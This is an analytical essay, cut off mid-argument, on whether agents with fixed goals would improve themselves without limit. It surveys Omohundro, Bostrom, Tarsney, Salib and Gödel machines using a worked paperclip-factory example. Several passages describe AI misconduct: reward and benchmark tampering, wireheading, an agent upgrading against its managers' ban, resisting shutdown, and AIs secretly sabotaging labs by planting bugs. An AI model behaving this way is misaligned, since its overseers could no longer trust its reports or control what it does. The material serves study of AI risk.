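# Would a capable agent with a fixed motivator improve itself without limit, and can its initial design prevent that?

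## What a fixed motivator is, and what is in dispute

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself more capable or builds a more capable successor, and the improved system then does the same. When each gain brings the next one sooner, the process becomes runaway self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion. People have argued about this since the 1960s, and much of the debate has been about whether a machine that is good at designing machines could design one better than itself.

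Whether the machine *would* do so depends on its motivator, which is whatever in the machine determines the outcomes it pursues. The motivator might be a reward signal, a utility function or a goal the machine learned in training. A fixed motivator is one that the designers set at the start and do not intend to revise.

A fixed motivator seems to give a capable machine two conflicting incentives. Most goals are easier to reach with more capability, so the machine has a reason to improve itself. But a machine that can redesign itself can also redesign its motivator or feed it false information, and that may be a much easier way to get a high score.

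### Agents, rewards and utility functions

An agent is any system that repeatedly observes and acts. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal description in which, at each time step, the agent submits an action and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent observes at that step. The record of actions and percepts is the history, and the agent's policy is the rule that picks the next action from it. An agent needs no feelings or consciousness. It "wants" an outcome only in the sense that its policy favours actions the agent predicts will bring the outcome about.

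Capability is relative to goals too. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a more capable agent is better at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

A reward signal is a number that the agent receives as an input and that should track how well it is doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes objects around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Even here, the paper distinguishes the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, the number that reaches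 the agent. The observed reward depends on a program that computes it, sensors that feed the program, and often a channel through which people can update the program. An agent that maximises observed reward does the intended task only as long as these parts work as planned.

A utility function is a rule inside the agent that assigns a score to possible histories or outcomes. Reward is a special case, in which the score is the last reward received. A utility function can also take the agent's own actions into account, so a cleaning robot's rule could give no credit for a spotless camera image if the robot had covered the camera.

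Goals acquired in training are harder to identify, because nobody writes them. Training adjusts a model until its outputs score well, which leaves it with tendencies that produced good scores. These may match the task, or they may amount to reward-seeking, the tendency to do what the model believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers.

Agents also differ in how far ahead they count. This is the agent's horizon, and the usual way to set it is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the scores at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

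u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a score fifty steps from now has about half a percent of the weight of a score now, while with γ = 0.99 it has about 60 percent. An upgrade takes effort now and raises the score later, so two agents with the same goal but different values of γ can disagree about whether it is worthwhile.

Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its own workings. Everitt and colleagues model two kinds. The agent may replace its policy directly, or it may replace its utility function, which then changes its policy. Neither kind has to be clever or deliberate. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in their sense. Ordinary learning does not count, because a program that plays better chess after a thousand games still uses the same rule for turning experience into moves. Self-improvement is any self-modification,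 or building of a successor, that leaves the agent more capable.

The word "fixed" therefore describes only the designers' plans for the motivator. An agent with access to its own code or hardware will often have the means to change the motivator.

### Three positions

The oldest position is that a capable enough agent will improve itself without limit. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".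 Good says little about why a machine that could do this would do it. He touched on motive in a remark about a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. That removes the fear of being replaced as an obstacle, but it does not explain why a machine would want to improve itself. Later writers tried to fill the gap. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, counted self-improvement among the tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted".

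A second view is that the agent will tamper with its motivator first and then stop improving itself, because an agent clever enough to redesign itself is also clever enough to see that faking a high score takes less work than earning one. The best-known version is a joke by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reproduces. The brain engineer Ed Boyden raised a broader form of the worry in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009). He pointed out that a process that feeds on its own output can settle at a fixed point, a state that the process maps back onto itself, instead of growing. Motivation might fade as intelligence rises. A very advanced mind could calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games. Or something that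 imitates the satisfaction of a goal might capture the motivation, as drugs do in people. Boyden concluded that engineers would have to build in a motivation that survives the growth of intelligence, not that self-improvement must fail.

This second view has a small real precedent. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) retells the story of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules of thumb and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could meet that standard by doing nothing. Lenat's remedy was to separate the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could modify. The case is good evidence that a self-modifying program can adopt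 a goal that is easy to meet, but weaker evidence about an agent that looks ahead, because Eurisko had no model of what it would become after the change and so no basis for rejecting it.

The third position, held by Everitt and colleagues, is that the outcome depends on how the designers built the agent. In particular, it depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge a future in which its utility function has changed. A current-utility agent, which they call realistic, judges every future by the function it has now, and foresees the effects of changing itself. A future-utility agent, which they call hedonistic, judges each future moment by the function it will have at that moment. The two could start with the same utility function and the same abilities, and behave alike until one of them finds a way to alter itself.

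### One factory, three versions of its agent

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory. It orders wire, sets the machines and schedules repairs. A sensor at the end of the line detects each finished clip, a counter keeps the total, and a scoring rule inside the agent turns what the agent knows into a number to maximise. The agent also has access to the computers it runs on. The designers want paperclips. (Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, introduced the paperclip-making AI in 2003. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the appeal of the example is that clips seem harmless and nobody is likely to build such a machine.)

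The first version of the agent pursues high counter readings. It can get them by tampering with the counter or anything that feeds it, for example by writing a huge number into the counter's memory or passing one clip under the sensor all day. The general form of this trick is a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that a reward-maximising agent would use one, because it gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step with the box and an average below 1 without it.

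The second version is a future-utility agent, which tries to score well under whatever scoring rule it will have later. Its flaw is that it can install a new rule that gives full marks to everything, including an idle factory. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in a chess program. A bug in the text interface lets the program submit a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. The program then only has to stop anyone from restoring the old utility function. Such an agent may become a survival agent, which acts only to keep itself intact and running.

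The third version scores actual clips by its current rule. Editing the counter gains it nothing, because the rule is about clips. Installing an easier rule would be counterproductive, because the agent can foresee that its later self would stop making clips, an outcome its current rule scores poorly. But the agent detects clips only through sensors, so if its rule in practice treats "the sensor reports a clip" as "there is a clip", it has the same flaw as the version that seeks high readings. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own result on current-utility agents, which shows that the chess program would leave its utility function alone, but not that it would refrain from altering the chessboard program that supplies its inputs.

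All of these tricks subvert the motivator: they get a high score by altering the signal or the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The literature often calls this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and lost interest in food. Some authors use the word only for tampering with inputs, while others also apply it to rewriting the reward function. Subversion is different from exploiting a badly written rule. If the rule accepts any bent piece of wire and the factory turns out useless scraps, the factory is exploiting the designers' mistake without altering the signal or the rule.

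### Who is doing the improving?

The agent discussed so far chooses to improve itself. In much of what people now call recursive self-improvement, a company instead orders an AI to help build the next one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The AI company Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance with code, with substantial uncertainty.

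None of this requires Claude to want a better version of itself. The company has the motive, provides the money and decides which changes to keep. AI progress would therefore not necessarily stall even if agents had no reason to improve themselves. The second position is also somewhat weaker here, because a company whose model faked its own score and went idle would presumably discard it and train another.

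The motivator still matters in the company's case, though less obviously. Salvaggio, drawing on a technical paper, notes that every improvement loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement. If a company tells a model to raise a benchmark score, the model may tamper with the benchmark, and the company may then build on a gain that never happened. That failure could be harder to catch than an idle machine, because the work appears to be going well.

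### What a judge of a design has to ask

To predict how a particular agent will behave, whether the factory agent or a real one, we have to work through several questions. The early ones concern an agent that chooses for itself, and most of the later ones also apply to the company's loop.

1. Does improvement pay? The factory agent has to divert time and money from making clips in order to upgrade itself, and with a short horizon it may never earn them back.
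2. Can the agent trust its successor? If it writes a cleverer planner and hands over the factory, it is relying on choices that it could not have made itself and may be unable to predict.
3. Can growth feed on itself? An upgrade that makes the agent a tenth more capable does not necessarily make the next upgrade any easier to find.
4. Will the agent subvert its motivator? The three versions of the factory agent have different weak points, and an agent may or may not have a reason to exploit the one it has.
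5. What follows if it does? The second position assumes that the agent then stops, but an agent with a perfect counter reading might still care a good deal about who can reach the counter.
6. What does a trained model really want? The factory agent's motivator is known by stipulation. For a trained model, somebody has to find it out from behaviour or from the model's internals.
7. Which design choices help? Designers can choose how the agent scores the future, and they can limit how much it wants. They can also put a gate in its way, a test or reviewer that decides whether a proposed change to the agent takes effect.

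## Does making itself more capable serve the agent's goal?

Omohundro filled the gap in Good's argument by claiming that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to improve itself. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave the year before, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. Once such a system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware. Most actions affect only one or a few outcomes, but a faster algorithm or a better way of learning improves the system's performance from then on. A system that looks ahead will therefore rate such changes highly, even if it doesn't value intelligence for its own sake.

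*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applied the argument to a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Finding and installing a better search algorithm takes resources once but helps the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to make the change early. It will move memory and computing time to whichever part of itself would add most to its expected score. Eventually it will want to redesign itself completely, which requires an accurate model of its own workings and a clear statement of its goal.

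In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) made the stronger claim that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. His 2008 proviso that something may counteract the drive makes the claim easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about a particular agent until we know whether anything in that agent counteracts the drive.

Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argued that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge that willpower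 might resist, whereas most people have good reasons to file a tax return but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom counted cognitive enhancement among these convergent goals because better reasoning leads to better decisions, but he attached several qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. If intelligence takes up time or storage space, the agent may prefer less of it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Some improvements are also useless to a particular agent. A bookmaker can take money from someone whose probability estimates are inconsistent, but an agent that never bets loses little by leaving its own inconsistent. An agent might even have a final goal that requires it not to know certain things.

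Bostrom expected a rational agent to value enhancing itself very highly in one special case: when its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, with a chance of shaping the whole future to suit itself. In other cases, how much an agent should improve its own abilities depends on the benefits and drawbacks.

### When an upgrade is worth the time

The factory agent makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose it makes one clip a day and has T days in which to make as many as it can. One round of self-improvement takes ten days, during which the factory stands idle, and multiplies daily output by 1.5 from then on. Upgrades should come first, because an early upgrade raises output on more days than a late one. If the agent carries out k rounds and then makes clips until time runs out, its total is

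1.5ᵏ × (T − 10k)

With T = 100, the totals look like this:

| Rounds of upgrading | Clips per day afterwards | Days left | Total clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 90 | 135 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 70 | 236 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 50 | 380 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 30 | 513 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 20 | 513 |
| 9 | 38.4 | 10 | 384 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is seven or eight rounds of upgrades, which yields about five times as many clips as no upgrades. With T = 20, the best plan is not to upgrade. One upgrade would leave ten days at 1.5 clips a day, for a total of 15, while an agent that never upgraded would make 20.

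If R days remain, another round multiplies daily output by 1.5 but leaves only R − 10 days to use it. The round therefore increases total output only if 1.5 × (R − 10) is greater than R, which means more than 30 days must remain. The 100-day agent has exactly 30 days left after seven rounds, so the eighth makes no difference. The 20-day agent starts below this threshold.

The threshold depends on how much each upgrade raises output and how long it takes. If an upgrade takes c days and multiplies output by g, it increases total output when more than gc/(g − 1) days remain. For ten-day upgrades that double output, the threshold is 20 days. For ten-day upgrades that raise output by only a tenth, it is 110 days, so the 100-day agent would never upgrade.

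An agent's motive to improve itself can be strong and still end. The 100-day agent spends at least 70 days making no clips, which an onlooker could easily mistake for an obsession with self-improvement, and then it stops upgrading and starts making them. Omohundro's chess robot has no deadline, so whatever it gives up once to improve itself looks small compared with the later gains. This is a large part of why his conclusion sounds so general.

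Discounting gives a more extreme result. Suppose the factory can run forever, but the agent weights each day's clips by a discount factor γ. A round of upgrading then multiplies the value of the whole future by 1.5 × γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.9 that is about 0.52, so the agent never upgrades. With γ = 0.99 it is about 1.36, so every upgrade is worthwhile, however many the agent has already made. An agent that followed this rule would keep upgrading and never make a clip. This absurd result depends on assuming that every upgrade takes the same time and raises output by the same proportion, which no real engineering project could sustain indefinitely. But the example shows that a modest change in patience can sharply alter an agent's behaviour. Bostrom also listed a discount rate high enough to discourage investment among the reasons why even an unrivalled superintelligence might not develop a technology.

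A modest goal also weakens the motive to self-improve, though perhaps less than one would expect. If the factory agent needs only 50 clips in 100 days, it can make them without upgrading. Bostrom considered an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and pointed out that, after making them, it could still use resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Each check would add less than the last, but the agent would carry on if using resources had no downside and it had nothing better to do. It might also want better instruments for checking and better judgement to interpret the results.

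The calculation leaves out some downsides, including the risk that the upgraded agent will have other goals. It also assumes that the agent cares only about clips.

### From useful to pursued

An action can be useful for an agent's goal without the agent taking it. Bostrom infers from an action's usefulness that the agent will likely take it, and philosophers have recently examined that inference more closely.

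Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to make the step precise. Power here means the range of outcomes, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and self-improvement is one way of gaining it. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney drew its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no possible function, and has practically no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent then maximises expected utility. A goal is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose it as to pass it up, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent will choose it with probability 1.

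Tarsney proved that some kinds of power meet these standards. If one option gives the agent everything the other does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will take it with probability 1, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Tarsney applied the result to self-improvements that let an agent extract more information from the evidence it already has. The agent can always ignore the extra information and do what it would have done without it, so the improvement never shrinks its range. This is closely related to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

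This result depends largely on the upgrade being free. The factory agent's upgrade takes ten days, which rules out some options. An agent with 20 days loses the chance to make 20 clips. Even an agent with 100 days loses the chance to deliver a clip tomorrow, which matters if that is its goal. Tarsney acknowledged that most real choices involve such trade-offs, and proved that no measure of power can settle all of them without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

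The proof uses a choice between two abilities. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the first ability, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome should take the first ability, because the second would leave a 1 in 12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only to achieve one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Which ability is more useful therefore depends on the agent's goal. Likewise, if one upgrade makes an agent better at avoiding disasters and another makes it better at achieving a specific outcome, we cannot say which upgrade agents in general would choose.

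It is easier to predict that an agent will seek power when it could gain a great deal of it. Whatever an agent wanted, it would do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome with certainty as in any other position, and Tarsney showed that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. This supports Bostrom's special case of the first superintelligence. It gives much less support to predictions about an agent among many others of similar strength, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other things the agent may value.

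### Agents that want several things

The arithmetic was easy for the factory agent because it had a single goal, but an agent may have many. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to the related argument that agents will resist being switched off because survival helps with almost any goal. Survival may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Unless we know all the agent's goals and their weights, we cannot infer that it will try to survive just because survival would help with one of them.

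The same gap exists for self-improvement. Suppose the 100-day factory agent also cares about its managers' instructions, and they have told it not to upgrade itself without permission. If each unauthorised upgrade counts against it as much as losing 50 clips, the agent will still carry out seven upgrades, because 513 clips minus a penalty of 350 leaves 163, which is more than the 100 it would get by obeying. If the penalty is 60 clips per upgrade, the best it can do by disobeying is about 96, so it will not upgrade. The two agents have the same goals and opportunity and differ only slightly in one weight, so somebody who knew only that both wanted clips could not tell which one would upgrade itself.

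People can also affect the choice by speaking up. Thorstad argued that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing may lead to something bad. An agent that cares about human wishes may then prefer to stop, even though it would have preferred to continue if nobody had asked. A manager's objection to an upgrade could work the same way if the agent cares about the manager's wishes and takes the objection as a sign that it has overlooked something.

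Omohundro and Bostrom could accept most of this. Neither needs to claim that every agent will improve itself, because a drive can be counteracted, for example by an instruction that outweighs the gain. They could add that self-improvement is harder to resist than Thorstad's example suggests. An agent that refuses to shut down opposes the people who want to turn it off, whereas becoming more capable need not set it against anyone and helps with many goals at once. If the factory agent cares about clips, the electricity bill and its managers' approval, better planning could serve all three. Having several goals therefore doesn't weaken the motive unless the upgrade would harm one of them, such as obeying a ban, and that goal carries enough weight.

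This reply seems right, but it makes the prediction depend on what designers put into the agent. Tarsney raised a similar issue about agents that dislike seeking power. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so on balance such agents may still tend to seek power. But we usually know something about the goals, because people choose how to build and train the agent. Tarsney offered no argument that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws.

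Thorstad gave a reason to doubt that they will. In one formal argument for shutdown resistance, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, however strangely that function treats new situations. Thorstad objected that trained systems generalise, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. A system trained to ask before making large changes might likewise ask before making a new kind of change. This is a reasonable expectation, but a system's response to ordinary requests may be a poor guide to how it would behave if it had a chance to make itself vastly more capable.

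How much certainty the argument needs depends on what it is used for. Even odds don't help much in predicting what a given agent will do, but Tarsney remarked that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is more than enough to worry about when deciding whether to take precautions.

### Capable but unwilling

The philosopher David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion allows for machines that are unwilling to build more intelligent ones. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued that once there are systems more intelligent than any human, there will be systems far more intelligent still, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers assumed that anyone with an ability, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use that ability, so defeaters are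 either situational or motivational. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are a lack of motivation, or a contrary motivation that blocks the work.

This version omits Good's word "unquestionably." The argument shows at most what capable systems could do, and leaves open whether they will want to do it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but he also thought it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

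People might also decide against building more intelligent systems, or stop others from building them, and advanced AI systems might do the same. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than humans that would prevent anyone from building others like it until people understood the risks better. Chalmers, in a later reply also titled *The Singularity*, thought the idea deserved serious consideration but argued that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built an ordinary system more intelligent than the nanny.

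A similar worry arises even if many machines are not motivated to improve themselves, because a single one that is might be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers answered that this depends on which kind arrives first. If the self-improving system comes first, it may well succeed, but if it comes later, existing systems may be able to hold it back.

Designers could also try to make a system unwilling to improve itself. Chalmers suggested giving the first highly capable systems a strong dislike of creating further systems, so that people could study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. He called this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admitted that it was very far from foolproof. Omohundro had already argued against a similar safeguard, in which a system feels revulsion at the thought of editing its own source code. If the system's goal still favours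 improvement, he said, it will treat the revulsion as one more problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to do the computations it cannot do itself, or run a new layer of software on top of the old code and improve that layer instead.

Omohundro's objection works well against a dislike of one particular method, but less well against Chalmers's proposal, because a system that dislikes creating further systems would also dislike creating a separate agent. However, it might not count the extra layer of software as a further system. To rule that out, designers would have to make the system dislike becoming more capable by any route, and they would have to define what counts as becoming more capable. A factory agent that reads a manual on wire tension also becomes more capable, but its designers presumably want it to read the manual.

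A system might also decline to create a successor without being specially designed to, because it is intelligent enough to see that doing so is not in its interests. Chalmers mentioned this possibility only briefly, but it is central to Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), which argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved AI threatens the original much as a smarter-than-human AI threatens people.

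## Can the agent trust an improved version of itself?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, circulated a first version of his argument in May 2023, and Lawfare published the full paper a year later. He borrows the three premises of the usual case for fearing highly capable AI. First, any level of capability can go with any goal, so a very capable system need not want what its makers want. Second, such a system has reasons to protect itself and gather resources (instrumental convergence). Third, alignment, the task of giving a system the goals one intends, is hard. These premises apply whether the maker is a person or an AI.

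### Why a successor might not share the goal

Suppose the factory agent builds a more capable successor and sends it to collect steel. The successor could start by dismantling the agent's computers. To prevent this, the agent could instead give the successor the same goal as the agent, but Salib thinks this will often fail.

Some goals are about what the agent itself does. Training usually rewards a system for its own actions, because a system that got credit for every paperclip in the world would learn little about making them. If the agent's goal is "clips that I make", a successor with a copy of that goal will want to make the clips itself. It will then compete with the original agent for the same wire, and it is the better competitor. Salib accepts that an agent that values all clips equally, whoever makes them, avoids this problem. Such an agent might even welcome being replaced by its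 successor.

More fundamentally, training may not produce the goal that the scoring rule describes. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a world with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys, which had always correlated with success during training. Salib expects this to be the normal result of training, partly because many other goals correlate with the intended one and concrete goals are easier to plan around. Developers also tend to discard systems that visibly pursue the score itself.

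An agent trained to make clips might actually care about bending wire. If it trains a successor with the same scoring rule, the successor may discover that casting clips is quicker and come to care about casting. The successor would score higher, but it would no longer pursue what the original agent cares about. The agent cannot simply copy its actual goal into the successor, because that goal is encoded somewhere among billions of parameters that neither people nor the agent can interpret.

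This part of the argument is convincing for trained systems, but much less so for an agent whose utility function is a separate piece of code that refers to clips in general, because that agent can copy the code.

### When the danger would stop an AI

An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it recognises the danger and can't yet remove it. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Whether the AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires them.

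| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, before Salib considers likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
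| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects an AI to gain easier abilities first, and he ranks recognising the risk of self-improvement as the easiest and alignment as the hardest. To recognise the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs skill in AI research. Aligned successors are probably a small minority of the capable successors it could build, so it would probably find many unsafe improvements before a safe one. Similarly, most people understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, but few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment.

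He therefore predicts that AIs will reach roughly human ability, recognise the danger and stop improving until they can align their successors, at least if they have any say. They have little say when a company runs the improvement process, so continued progress there doesn't refute his prediction. He also excludes tools that improve AI at people's direction and aren't aware of their own goals.

Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the argument about this risk and apply it to AIs that build AIs, but that doesn't show AIs would act on it, since people can explain it too and keep building more capable systems. He attributes this partly to an arms race, and thinks AIs might coordinate better because they could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and there would be few of them at first. He suggests they might even sabotage human research by corrupting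 data or planting bugs, and that this could protect people from the systems they are trying to build. But AIs that could secretly sabotage laboratories would be a serious danger whatever their motive.

Salib answers those who think the dangerous orders are more likely by arguing that if AIs learn alignment before self-improvement, alignment must be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably soon solve alignment too. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI that can pass on its goals may have goals that are bad for people, and passing on its own goals may be easier than giving a machine human goals.

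### Objections to Salib

Salib posted a shorter version on the AI Alignment Forum, where readers objected that an agent could change itself instead of building a rival. It could make small changes, test itself after each one, and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib replied that the changed agent might no longer share the original's goals and would then not want to restore the backup. An agent might stop just before its goals shifted, but probably only if it could read them in its own parameters. Salib's reply works well against an agent that hands over all control at once, but less well if the original keeps running and tests each change on a copy that it can switch off. Even then, a copy with different goals could behave well until the original released it.

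Other readers listed improvements that seem to leave goals alone, such as faster processors, better information, narrow tools, and temporary copies that the agent deletes once they finish a task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but he doubted that anyone could be certain which ones and thought the safer ones were less likely to transform an agent's abilities. In his paper, he adds that better hardware might require a new chip factory, which people could notice. Even a change in speed might alter priorities. For example, a simulated human brain running far faster than normal would find it hard to deal with a world that seemed almost frozen.

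This objection still weakens his conclusion considerably. An agent could make many low-risk improvements, which might make it better at checking the risky ones. If it did reach a plateau, that plateau could then be well above human level.

A related objection is that simple goals are easier to pass on. An agent that wants only paperclips might improve itself confidently while an agent that wants what people want hesitates, so caution would hold back the safer agents most. This is a real concern when the goal is a short program. But a goal that is simple to describe may have no simple form in a trained network, and Salib doubts that learned goals would be as simple as "bend wire" anyway.

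An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its goals can skip the checks, and it may end up with most of the money and computers if it competes for them with more careful agents. An agent could also copy itself because its instructions said to, without considering what the copy would value. Salib's best answer is his hope that AIs will coordinate, but he concedes that coordination may break down as more of them become able to improve themselves.

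Perhaps no single agent needs to solve the whole problem. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay about keeping AIs obedient to people, each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor. Each generation is also more capable than the last, so checking its successor need not become harder. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that wants to preserve its own goal. The essay also suggests that a weaker system could train a stronger one by collecting old forecasting questions, withholding the answers, and grading the stronger system's predictions.

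Commenters objected that the essay assumes a trustworthy first system, and that alignment is much harder to grade than forecasts. One cited a simulated hand that learned from human ratings to *look* as though it was holding a ball. A successor could likewise learn to look as though it shared the agent's goal. The author replied that the first system would need to be trustworthy only on research tasks much like those in its training, which is a lower standard than being safe with unlimited power. They therefore disagree largely about whether anyone could tell that the first system met even that standard.

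### How much distrust is enough

The factory agent can weigh the danger against the gain. Suppose again that it has 100 days, and that each ten-day upgrade multiplies output by 1.5. This time, each successor keeps the goal with probability p and otherwise makes no clips at all. An upgrade then multiplies expected output by 1.5p, which gives these results:

| Chance that each successor keeps the goal | Best number of upgrades | Expected clips |
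|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 or 8 | 513 |
| 95% | 7 | 358 |
| 80% | 4 or 5 | 124 |
| 70% | 0 | 100 |

If its goal has a 95 percent chance of surviving each upgrade, the agent still carries out seven upgrades, although the chance that the goal survives all of them is about 70 percent. Recognising the danger therefore stops the agent only if the danger is large compared with the gain. An agent that expects people to switch it off soon has even less to lose by taking the risk. But for an agent that needs only 50 clips, even a small risk is not worth taking.

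This arithmetic favours the view that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for this view.

### A machine that demands proof

An agent could limit itself to changes that it can prove will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such an agent in *Gödel Machines*.

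The machine starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms, formal statements that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility function it should maximise. The searcher works through candidate programs and proofs until it finds a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that the rewrite will increase utility. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may even destroy the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber notes in his survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007).

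The proof must show that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search, since the search might find a better rewrite later. A modest improvement over the old code would fail if it ruled out a much larger one. This is why Schmidhuber could claim, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), that each rewrite is globally optimal and that the machine cannot get stuck on a local improvement.

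That guarantee can fail if the axioms describe the factory wrongly, because the machine may then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It will also pass up useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber argued that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either, but engineers often adopt improvements that have done well in tests without proving them useful.

Recent self-improving programs rely on tests too. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and use benchmark scores to decide which versions to develop further. The paper reports that an agent's score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement.

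### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Even an agent with perfect axioms has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Call the agent's proof system T. The agent takes an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal. It now wants to build a successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule, but finds proofs much faster. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because if it could work them all out in advance, it wouldn't need the successor. It has to reason about them in general:

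1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
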